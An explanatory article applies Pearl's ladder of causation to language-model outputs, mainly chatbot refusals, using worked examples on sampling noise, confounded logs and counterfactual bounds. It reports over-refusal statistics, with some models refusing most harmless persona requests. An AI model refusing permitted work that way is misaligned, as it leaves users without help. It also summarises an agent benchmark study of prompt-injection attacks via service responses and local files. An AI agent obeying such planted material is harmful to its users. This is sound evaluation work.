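# Pearl's ladder of causation and questions about what a language model would have said

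## What are the three kinds of causal question, and how do they apply to a language model?

The ladder of causation, or Pearl's causal hierarchy, is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification of causal questions into three rungs. Association questions are about which things occur together, intervention questions are about what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The standard examples come from medicine and economics, where researchers see data but rarely the process that produced it. More recently, researchers have applied the ladder to large language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies.

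Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model refuses to answer. A run is a single generation like this one, including its context, settings, random numbers and output. Someone investigating the refusal might ask whether the model tends to refuse prompts like this one. They might ask whether rewording such prompts, for instance by adding that the answer will go on a safety poster, would change the refusal rate. Or they might ask whether the model would still have refused in this particular run if the user had mentioned the poster.

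The questions sound alike, but a "yes" to one can go with a "no" to another, and they call for different evidence.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Here X is the wording of the prompt and Y is the reply. A question of association is about how often an output occurs among observed cases that have some feature, such as how often prompts with a particular wording end in refusal. This is written as the conditional probability P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x. A company could estimate it by counting refusals among the prompts with that wording in its logs. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop whose customers are more likely to buy floss if they buy toothpaste. The sales records are enough to establish this, even if nobody knows why it is so.

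Whether rewording would change the refusal rate is a question of intervention, which means setting the wording from outside, letting everything else run as usual and looking at the outputs. Pearl writes this P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that x was set rather than just observed. Users who mention a safety poster of their own accord may differ from other users in ways that also affect refusals, so P(refusal | poster) in the logs may not equal P(refusal | do(poster)) in an experiment. The shop has the same problem if it wants to know what doubling a price would do, because its old figures come from customers who were responding to other market conditions.

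The question about this one user is a unit-level counterfactual. It is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the output would have been y had the wording been x, given that the wording was in fact x′ and the output was y′. The events to the right of the bar happened, and the supposition on the left contradicts them. In Pearl's example, Joe has two years of college and a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn had he finished. The "unit" is the single case the question is about, which is usually a patient, a student or a customer in the literature and is a run of the model here.

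Adding the poster to the prompt and sending it again doesn't settle the counterfactual, because the model picks its words partly at random and the second run uses new random numbers. The new output is one fresh draw from P(y | do(x)), and it gives no information about what the original run's random numbers would have produced with the poster in the prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) says that interventions only let us sample "unrelated new observations".

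Ravfogel and colleagues also complain that people who study language models use the three terms loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also apply the three rungs to refusal, but their X is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Finding activations that predict refusal is association. Overwriting them and measuring how the refusal rate changes is intervention. Asking which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered is a counterfactual question. They then annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, and about half could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the evidence supported. They based many of those readings on the claim's verb ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure is a rough measure of loose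 wording, not an estimate of how many findings are wrong.

### Structural causal models and Pearl's three steps

Calculating any of these probabilities requires a description of how the variables produce one another. Pearl uses a structural causal model, which consists of a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and an unobserved noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. The equations are deterministic (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024, *From Probability to Counterfactuals*). All the randomness comes from the noise, so once the noise has taken a value u, every other variable is determined. An intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The value that Y then takes for noise u is called the potential response, written Y_x(u).

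*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a small model of a clinic that can illustrate all three rungs. Its one adjustable number is set to 0.1 here. The noise U is a patient's age, scaled from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly across that range. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients whose U is at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if U is below 0.3.

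Treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records. Of the patients who got it, 37.5% recovered, while none of those who got treatment 0 did. The treatment 0 patients were all old. In an experiment that assigned treatments regardless of age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. So association and intervention lead to different choices of treatment. A further question is whether a particular patient who did not recover on treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0.

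Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) traces the procedure to his 2009 work.

1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction). The patient got treatment 1, so U is below 0.8. The patient did not recover, so U is at least 0.3.
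2. Make the change (action). Replace the doctors' rule with treatment 0.
3. Recompute with the inferred noise (prediction). Recovery on treatment 0 needs U below 0.4, and one fifth of the range from 0.3 to 0.8 lies below 0.4.

The answer is 20%, half the recovery rate that the experiment finds for treatment 0 in patients in general. The two numbers differ because the failure of treatment 1 was evidence about this patient. If the clinic had recorded the patient's age, there would be nothing to infer in the first step, and the answer would be yes or no.

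### Why a lower rung almost never settles a higher one

The clinic calculation was easy because we knew the equations. Researchers usually don't know them and have only data, either records or, at best, the results of experiments. Which of the three kinds of causal question can they answer from data alone?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from a lower rung almost never settle the questions on a higher one. "Almost never" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its lower-rung facts determine all its higher-rung facts. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces identical observations but responds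 differently to some intervention.

The gap between intervention and counterfactual is less intuitive, because it means that even a good experiment can leave causal questions unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with an example adapted from one of Pearl's. One fair coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment, and a second, hidden fair coin affects whether the patient lives. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing, and the patient lives if the hidden coin lands heads. In another, treated patients live on heads and untreated patients live on tails. In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients live, so no trial of any size could tell the two worlds apart.

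If a patient took the treatment and died, the hidden coin must have landed tails. This patient would have died anyway in the world where the treatment does nothing, but would certainly have lived without it in the other world. Whether the treatment killed the patient therefore depends on a fact that doesn't affect the results of any experiment.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how many more bits are needed to specify the counterfactuals once the outcome of every experiment that sets variables to fixed values is known. In one family of models constructed for this purpose, the missing information grows in proportion to the number of variables, and in another it grows with the square of that number. These results don't predict the size of the gap for any particular system, but they show that a short addition to the experimental results is not always enough to specify the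 counterfactuals.

A researcher can get around the theorem in two ways, and both matter for language models. The first is to add assumptions. A counterfactual is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so the answer depends on whether the assumptions are right. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) frames identifiability as every model that satisfies the assumptions giving the same answer. The second way is to know the mechanism already. The theorem limits what a researcher can infer from data when the equations are unknown, so it does not limit a researcher who knows them. Bareinboim and colleagues note that such a researcher can "read off" any causal quantity by calculation or simulation. They suggest that this may be feasible in molecular biology and Newtonian physics, but is close to hopeless for most systems, especially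 those that involve people.

A language model is a computer program, and whoever holds its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can inspect every step of it.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, symbols or numbers, plus a special token that ends the reply. To write each token, the model feeds the context, meaning the prompt and whatever it has written so far, into a neural network with fixed weights. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A sampler then uses these probabilities and some noise to pick one token. The model adds that token to the end of the context and repeats the process until the sampler picks the end token.

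Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write this loop as a structural causal model. At step i,

D_i = f_D(S_{i−1}), T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), S_i = S_{i−1} ∘ T_i.

S is the text so far, D is the list of token probabilities, T is the chosen token, U is the noise, and ∘ means "followed by". The function f_D is the network, and f_T is the sampler's rule for choosing a token from the probabilities and noise. Both functions are deterministic, so the only sources of randomness are U and, if we don't know what users will type, the prompt.

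Temperature is a setting that controls how much room chance gets. The model divides every logit by the temperature τ before it computes probabilities, so that

P(token v) = exp(logit of v / τ) / (sum of exp(logit of w / τ) over all tokens w).

In a simplified version of the cleaning products example, the first token can only be "Sorry", which begins a refusal, or "Never", which begins an answer ("Never mix bleach with ammonia"). If the logit of "Sorry" is higher by 1.39, the odds of refusal at temperature 1 are 4 to 1, so the model refuses 80% of the time. The odds rise to 16 to 1 (94%) at temperature 0.5 and fall to 2 to 1 (67%) at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. By convention, the sampler always picks that token when the temperature is exactly zero.

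The noise usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same series, and once the series is fixed, so is the reply. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that in their version of the model, the text is deterministic given the noise. But the seed alone doesn't determine which number goes with which token. If a rerun starts halfway through a reply, the first number in the series goes to a later token than it did originally, which is why Chatzi and colleagues warn that reusing the seed is not sufficient for a counterfactual.

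Sampling noise quite often decides whether a model refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels under different seeds. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones. Still, for prompts whose labels varied, "the model refuses" describes how often it refuses, and the result of any one run depended on the seed.

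At temperature zero the seed should make no difference, yet in the same experiment 5% to 12% of prompts still got different labels. Larsen attributes this partly to mistakes by the labelling model and partly, it seems likely, to tiny variations in the arithmetic of graphics processors. The division between a deterministic network and a random sampler therefore describes the mathematics, which real hardware follows only approximately.

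A counterfactual about a reply reuses the noise from the original run, whereas an intervention on the reply draws fresh noise. Chatzi and colleagues use an example in which someone asks a model for its favourite colour, and it replies that its favourite is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with fresh noise, it might thank the user for asking and return the question. This is a valid sample of what the model writes after "purple", but it is unrelated to the original run. With the original noise restored at each position, the model in their illustration continues by saying that purple is the colour of lavender. The sentence keeps its structure, and the differences result from the change of colour.

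Pearl's three steps work on the refusal as they did on the patient. Suppose the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and always considers "Sorry" first, so that with the original wording it picks "Sorry" whenever u is below 0.8. Suppose also that mentioning the poster lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.4. In an experiment with many runs that mention the poster, 40% would end in refusal. For a single run that ended in refusal with the original wording, we infer that u was below 0.8, change the wording, and recompute. Half of that range lies below 0.4, so the chance that this run would still have ended in refusal is 50%. If somebody recorded u as 0.7, we know that this run would have produced an answer with the poster.

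This answer depends on the order in which the sampler considers the tokens, which is the hidden coin problem again. A different sampler might consider the most probable token first. With the original wording nothing changes, since "Sorry" is the most probable. With the poster, "Never" is the most probable at 0.6, so the sampler picks "Never" when u is below 0.6 and "Sorry" otherwise. The refusal rates are still exactly 80% and 40%, but the run with u = 0.7 would now have been a refusal. No experiment on outputs could distinguish the two samplers, yet they imply opposite answers about the same run.

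The network's probabilities are enough to answer questions about association and intervention, but counterfactuals also require specifying how the sampler turns noise into a token. Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues both make this point and adopt one particular rule, the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. At temperature zero, no such rule is needed in theory, because the sampler uses no noise. Every run with the same context gives the same reply, so an experiment with the new wording also answers the counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues list a system of this kind, in which one variable copies another, among the rare exceptions to the theorem.

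### Outputs and reasoning

The discussion so far treats the language model as a system with causes and effects inside it. Whether the model can itself reason about causes in the world is a separate question. Pearl was addressing this second question when he wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen "if we ban cigarettes". Chatbots now respond to such questions every day, and many papers test how well they do, mostly with multiple-choice questions, according to Chatzi and colleagues. Emadi describes the scores on recent benchmarks as uneven.

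Those scores are irrelevant to whether our user would have got an answer by mentioning the poster. Even if a model failed every causal puzzle, its weights and sampler would still determine a response to each combination of wording and noise. The model's causal reasoning does become relevant when someone asks it directly, "Would you have refused if I had told you about the poster?" The reply comes from another run, with a longer context and new noise, so it is a prediction about the earlier run and may be wrong.

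## What can logs show, and what does an experiment add?

A chatbot's logs are enough to answer questions of association, but questions of intervention are harder, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company's log contains 1,000 prompts, 500 polite and 500 rude. Some of the requests are harmless and others are risky. The model refuses 5% of the harmless requests and 65% of the risky ones, whatever the tone.

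| Tone | Harmless prompts | Risky prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 400 (20 refusals) | 100 (65 refusals) | 500 (85 refusals, 17%) |
| Rude | 100 (5 refusals) | 400 (260 refusals) | 500 (265 refusals, 53%) |

The model refuses 17% of the polite prompts and 53% of the rude ones, but making a rude prompt polite doesn't change its chance of being refused. Rude users in this log tend to ask for riskier things, and refusal depends on the risk. Statisticians call riskiness a confounder because it affects the outcome and is also correlated with the supposed cause.

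In Pearl's notation, P(refusal | rude) is 53%, but P(refusal | do(rude)) is 35%. If somebody rewrote all 1,000 prompts to be rude, 500 would still be harmless and 500 would still be risky, so the model would refuse 25 + 325 = 350 of them. P(refusal | do(polite)) is 35% for the same reason. A company that wants to forecast how many of next week's rude prompts the model will refuse should still use the 53%, as long as its users stay the same.

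Developers meet this problem when they use logs to choose between models or prompts. Some services have a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that if the router sends the hardest queries to the largest model, that model can look worse than it is. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, describe the same problem with standard instructions that a company adds to its users' queries. Instructions that the company tried on easy queries look better than they are.

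### When a log is enough

The invented log has a column for risk, so an analyst can correct the comparison. The method is called back-door adjustment. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, explain it as grouping the data by the confounder, comparing the outcomes within each group, and averaging over the groups. For a confounder C,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

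The difference between polite and rude is zero in both the harmless group and the risky group, so the estimated effect of tone is zero.

This works only if the analyst has a record of every confounder and each group contains both rude and polite prompts. If all the rude prompts had been risky and all the polite ones harmless, the analyst could not have compared the two tones within a group.

Pryzant and colleagues asked whether polite letters of complaint get faster responses. Polite letters may also differ from others in topic or length, which can affect the response too. To deal with this, they assume that the official who answers sees only the letter. If so, any confounder must have left some trace in the text, and adjusting for the text is enough.

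The argument fits a language model even better than an official. A user's mood, job and intentions can affect the reply only through the context, so if the same model answered every prompt with the same settings, a log of complete contexts includes all the confounders. But a log almost never contains both a polite and a rude version of a prompt with everything else the same. The analyst has to reduce each text to some features and hope that they include whatever affects the reply. For routers, Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context suffice.

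Labels are another source of error. A million prompts are too many to label by hand, so a classifier marks the polite ones and makes some mistakes. Pryzant and colleagues prove that, once the analyst has adjusted for the text, these mistakes shrink the estimated effect if the classifier beats chance and politeness never helps in some texts while hurting in others. For example, if 10% of the prompts labelled polite are really rude and 10% of those labelled rude are really polite, a true effect of 10 percentage points is estimated as 8. Without the adjustment, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

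There is some evidence that adjusting for the query is worth the effort. Chen and colleagues built a system that searches for the best instructions for each query, using a model that predicts from past data how well instructions will work. In one version, they first removed the part of the results that the query could explain. When they replaced this with an ordinary predictor and changed nothing else, the search did substantially worse, especially on hard queries.

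Pryzant and colleagues had no randomised trial to compare their method with, so they had to simulate the outcomes to check it. A company that wants to know how its chatbot responds to politeness can run a randomised trial.

### Setting the prompt

When the weights and settings are fixed, a model's reply depends only on its context and the sampling noise. An experimenter who writes the whole context and lets the sampler draw fresh noise is therefore sampling directly from P(y | do(x)), where x is the context and y is the reply. Medical trials assign treatments at random because patients' age and health also affect the outcome. The experimenter here has no such factors to adjust for, because the context is the only input besides the noise.

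If one complete context appeared thousands of times in the log, the log would give the same distribution as an experiment, since the noise doesn't depend on who typed the prompt. Confounding arises because questions are usually about one feature, such as tone, and users choose all the features of their prompts together. An experimenter removes this confounding by writing each request in both a polite and a rude tone. The invented model would refuse about 350 of the 1,000 polite versions and about 350 of the 1,000 rude ones.

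Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment like this at OpenAI, described in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. The researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new replies, changing only the user's name. One user had asked for five project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The name affected how often the model suggested projects for each field. The difference between names disappeared when the request said "some" instead of "5", so the effect of a name can depend on other details in the prompt.

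Replies vary from run to run, so a single pair is weak evidence. By chance, Mary might get advice to become a nurse and John might get advice to become a doctor. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted the pairs that fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted the number that fitted its reverse. Across random English prompts, the resulting rate for gender was below 0.1%. For requests to write a story, it was above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models.

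The researchers used only the first message because a different reply might have led the user to write something different next. Their experiment changes only the name, so it also misses differences in what groups of users ask about and how they write. If men and women phrase their requests differently and get different answers as a result, logs can reveal it. Which evidence is better depends on whether the question is about the effect of the name or the service people receive.

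### Changing only one thing

Changing only the tone of a prompt is harder than swapping a name. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put prefixes in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, before 570 multiple-choice questions, and ran each version ten times on four models. They measured accuracy, not refusal. Threatening prefixes lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy from 82.4% with no prefix to 71.2%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly, from 89.4% to 90.7%.

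These are effects of particular prefixes. The threats run to several sentences and mention death and destruction, while the neutral version adds no words, so hostility, length or the odd subject matter could each be responsible. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of the language that usually accompanies it, from the isolated effect, for which the rest of the text must have the same distribution in both conditions. The natural effect may be enough for a user who wants to know whether threats work, but a researcher who wants to know whether hostility itself matters needs the isolated effect.

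One solution is to have a language model rewrite each text with a different tone, but the model also changes other things. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score replies and help to train chatbots. When they told GPT-4o to change a text from negative to positive, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. Comparing the original texts with the rewrites would then measure the combined effect of sentiment and spelling. They instead have the text rewritten a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. This gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes are equally likely whichever way the sentiment is changed, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the sentiment.

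### A benchmark with the same fault as a log

Running a model on a benchmark's prompts may not settle a question about one feature either, because the benchmark's designers also chose the features together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found an example in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Each of its 300 pairs of tasks has a harmless version and a version with an attack, which is material planted to make the agent do something unsafe.

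An attack can reach the agent through an outside service's response or through something stored locally, such as a file, the agent's memory or a tool description. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know which route is more dangerous. They could label the route for 266 of the pairs, and 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks in those pairs came through service responses.

But service responses were also the route in 225 of the 266 labelled pairs (84.6%). The attacks succeeded about equally often by either route, in 58% of runs with service responses (7,810 of 13,500) and 56% of runs with local material (1,389 of 2,460). After adjustment for the kind of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.148 (95% interval 0.627 to 2.016), where 1 would mean no difference between the routes. The data are therefore compatible with service responses being considerably safer or considerably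 more dangerous than local material. There was also little data for the adjustment, because only one method of attack used both routes, and only 12 of that method's pairs used local material.

Restricting the comparison to runs where the agent had certainly met the attack doesn't make it reliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify the moment of first exposure in 96.65% of the service runs but only 69.31% of the local ones. In those runs, local attacks succeeded more often (66% against 58%), which reverses the order across all runs. Nobody knows how much of this reversal is due to the missing runs. Before calculating any success rates, the researchers had required that first exposure be identifiable in at least 70% of runs for each route. The local runs fell short, so they declared the measurement impossible to evaluate.

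The comparison would be much cleaner if the same attack reached the agent in the same task by both routes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that labelling finished transcripts cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. They argue that researchers should restore an agent partway through its run, change its history and let it continue.

### Probes, edits and claims about the inside of a model

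Joshi and colleagues, who applied the three rungs to a model's activations in their refusal example, also list what a researcher can conclude from each kind of evidence.

At the level of association, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about refusal. The layer may still not compute the refusal, because something represented in an earlier layer may affect both that layer's activations and the refusal. In the invented log, 76% of the refused prompts are rude, compared with 36% of the answered ones. A probe that detected only rudeness would therefore predict refusal better than chance, even though rudeness doesn't affect refusal.

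If overwriting a layer's activations changes the refusal rate, then editing that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Other parts of the network might also affect refusal, so the result doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism. The edit also might not work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

A counterfactual claim might be that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. The claim is only about that one pass through the network and implies nothing about other prompts. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, a view discussed in a later section.

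Their survey of 186 claims was a pilot study. It covered 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, drawn from conferences, workshops and preprints without a formal sampling scheme. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, extracted the claims and gave each one two ratings. The first was the highest rung that the method could support, for example rung one for a probe and rung two for overwriting activations. The second was the rung that the wording suggested, with "correlates with" on rung one, "mediates" on rung two, and "encodes" or "the circuit" on rung three. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

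Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. In total, 53.5% had some gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). For 12 of these claims, the gap depended only on the word "the" or a conventional verb. Counting them as having no gap lowers the share with a gap to 47.0%.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims independently. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods, 0.56 for the wording, and 0.11 for the models' confidence in their own ratings. All seven ratings of the wording matched in only 34% of cases. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34% of the claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Opus 4.5 found them in only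 42% on its second attempt, which used a fixed prompt and no search tools.

The headline figure depends a good deal on who is reading. Joshi and colleagues, for example, classify the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their survey instructions put it on rung three, but a checklist for authors in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that research on the insides of models is untrustworthy. The ratings did not account for hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Several other groups have also replicated findings from one of the papers they use to illustrate strong wording.

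### What averages hide

Experiments on prompts and activations usually produce averages, which can conceal large differences between prompts. In Dobariya and Kumar's experiment, tone changed the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 1.3 percentage points but had statistically significant effects in 39 of the 57 subjects. In the most sensitive subjects, such as professional law and formal logic, the best and worst tones were 18 to 23 points apart. Each subject had only ten questions, so a gap of that size is about two questions, and the ranking of subjects could easily change with a different set of questions.

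Averages over models can mislead in the same way. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse harmless requests more often when told to adopt a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim. They used 15 personas, 16 models and three tasks, combining personas with nine wordings at random. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, the models refused 14.68% of the time on average, but the average falls to about 5% without two old Llama 2 models, which refused 77% and 87% of the time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the average for all 16 models was 1.37%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the effect of personas has probably been exaggerated, and that earlier studies might have reached very different results with another task or model.

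A refusal rate also combines differences between prompts with differences between runs of the same prompt. A model that refuses 80% of the time might always refuse 80% of prompts and always answer the rest, so retrying a refused prompt would never work. Or it might refuse every prompt 80% of the time, so a user who tries five times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer.

In Larsen's experiment on harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of its replies, and 68% of the prompts got the same label in all 20 runs. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Every prompt about self-harm was stable, but there were only 15.

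Running each prompt many times separates these two cases, but the result is still an average over the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson's Paradox* point out that an average effect may be of limited use for working out how one individual would respond, but it is still causal.

In the invented example, tone has no average effect on refusals of risky prompts, but it could still change the outcome of individual runs, as with the hidden coin in the previous section. Perhaps 30% of runs would end in refusal with either tone, 35% only if the prompt were polite, and 35% only if it were rude. The experiment would still find a 65% refusal rate for each tone.

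## Why are individual counterfactuals out of reach for people and animals, and is a model different?

Doctors have long known that a treatment's average effect may not match the outcome for an individual patient. If a patient takes an aspirin and their headache goes within an hour, it might have gone without the aspirin, but nobody can repeat that hour to find out. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

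In Holland's notation, Y_t(u) is the outcome for unit u with the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome with the alternative, such as a placebo. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). On any one occasion a unit gets either t or c, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives for four years after the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. The surgery would have shortened her life by three years. We know this only because the example supplies both numbers, whereas a real doctor would see only the four years.

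Holland claims that we cannot observe both outcomes, but we may still be able to know them in some other way. If someone flicks a light switch and the light comes on, most people would say they know the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. They are assuming that the light would not have come on by itself. They would be less sure if it had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason.

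### Substitutes for the missing outcome

One way around the problem is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, as the experiments in the previous section do. Holland calls this the statistical solution and warns that if the effect varies a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

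The alternative, which Holland calls the scientific solution, is to substitute another observation for the missing one. The substitute can come from the same unit at another time, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on when the treatment happens (temporal stability) and that the first treatment wears off without affecting the response to the second (causal transience). It can also come from a different unit, provided that both units respond identically to each treatment (unit homogeneity).

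In a crossover trial, each patient takes both the drug and a placebo, in random order, with a gap between them for the first to wear off. This suits a stable, long-lasting condition such as mild asthma, but not an infection, because a patient cured by the first treatment no longer has the infection when the second begins.

A single-patient trial switches one person between drug and placebo many times. It can show that the drug usually helps this person, which is more useful to them than an average over strangers. But the result is still an average, over occasions rather than people, so it can't show whether the headache on one particular Tuesday would have gone away without the tablet. Running one prompt many times with fresh noise has the same limitation.

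Twin studies and experiments on inbred animals rely on unit homogeneity instead. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, but they can have different injuries, infections and jobs. Breeders produce inbred mice by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the mice in a strain are nearly identical genetically. If the mice were identical in every way that mattered, an experimenter would need only two, one for the drug and one for the placebo. Experimenters use groups because even inbred mice in the same cage respond differently.

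A weaker assumption is that the treatment has the same effect on every unit, even if the units' outcomes would differ without it. The average effect is then also the effect on each unit. Holland notes that researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing the average effect across subgroups. If it differs, the assumption is false, but if it doesn't, the effect may still vary within subgroups.

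### What perfect experiments still leave open

These assumptions would be necessary even with unlimited data, not only when samples are small or trials are imperfect. Suppose researchers have run a language model so often under two wordings of a request that they know its exact refusal rates: 30% under wording A and 60% under wording B. In one run under wording A, the model complied. Without such assumptions, the two rates don't determine the probability that it would have refused in that run under wording B.

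Compliance under A may be evidence about the run's noise, just as the failed treatment was evidence about the clinic's patient, so the obvious answer of 60% may be wrong.

Let q be the share of all runs that would comply under A and refuse under B. The run in question is one of the 70% that comply under A, so the answer is q / 0.70. The experiments limit q in both directions:

- Every run counted in q refuses under B, and only 60% of runs do that. So q is at most 0.60, and the answer is at most 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86.
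- Of the 60% that refuse under B, at most 30% could also refuse under A, because only 30% of runs refuse under A at all. The rest must comply under A. So q is at least 0.30, and the answer is at least 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.

Both extremes are possible. The table lists three couplings (rules for how the outcomes under A and B are linked) and how many of 100 runs are of each type under each coupling.

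| Coupling | Refuse under both | Refuse only under A | Refuse only under B | Comply under both | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| Independent draws | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 42/70 = 0.60 |
| Opposite ends | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

In the first row, one random number u between 0 and 1 decides both outcomes. The model refuses under A if u is below 0.3 and under B if u is below 0.6. If the model complied under A, u must be at least 0.3. It would have refused under B if u was also below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.3 out of 0.7.

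In the second row, each wording has its own random number, so the outcome under A doesn't help predict the outcome under B, and the obvious answer is right. In the third row, the model refuses under A when u is below 0.3 and under B when u is 0.4 or more, so every run that refuses under A complies under B. In every row, the model refuses 30 times out of 100 under A and 60 times out of 100 under B, and more experiments would only confirm those two rates.

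### The probability of necessity

Epidemiologists and lawyers have a version of the same question. If a worker handled a chemical and fell ill, how likely is it that the worker would have stayed healthy without the chemical? The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an outcome y would not have happened without x, given that both x and y did happen:

PN = P(y′_{x′} | x, y).

If x is wording A, x′ is wording B, y is compliance and y′ is refusal, this is the question about our run. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that when nothing confounds x and y, as in an experiment, PN lies between

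max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) and min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x).

With compliance at 0.70 under A and 0.40 under B, the bounds are again 0.43 and 0.86. They are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

Researchers most often add the assumption of monotonicity, which in medicine means that exposure to the risk never protects anyone. Here it would mean that no run complies under B but refuses under A, so the "refuse only under A" column is zero. Only the first row of the table then remains, and PN is exactly 0.43. Wording A's lower refusal rate doesn't support this assumption over the alternatives, because the rates are equally compatible with a model in which A causes refusals in 30% of runs and prevents them in 60%.

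The difference can matter in court. As Pearl explains, a defendant in a civil case is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened but for the defendant's action. Courts have often taken this to mean that the exposure must at least double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, doubling guarantees a PN of at least one half, but that the rule is conservative. Wording A multiplies the chance of compliance by only 1.75 (0.70 / 0.40), so it would fail the test even though its PN could be as high as 0.86.

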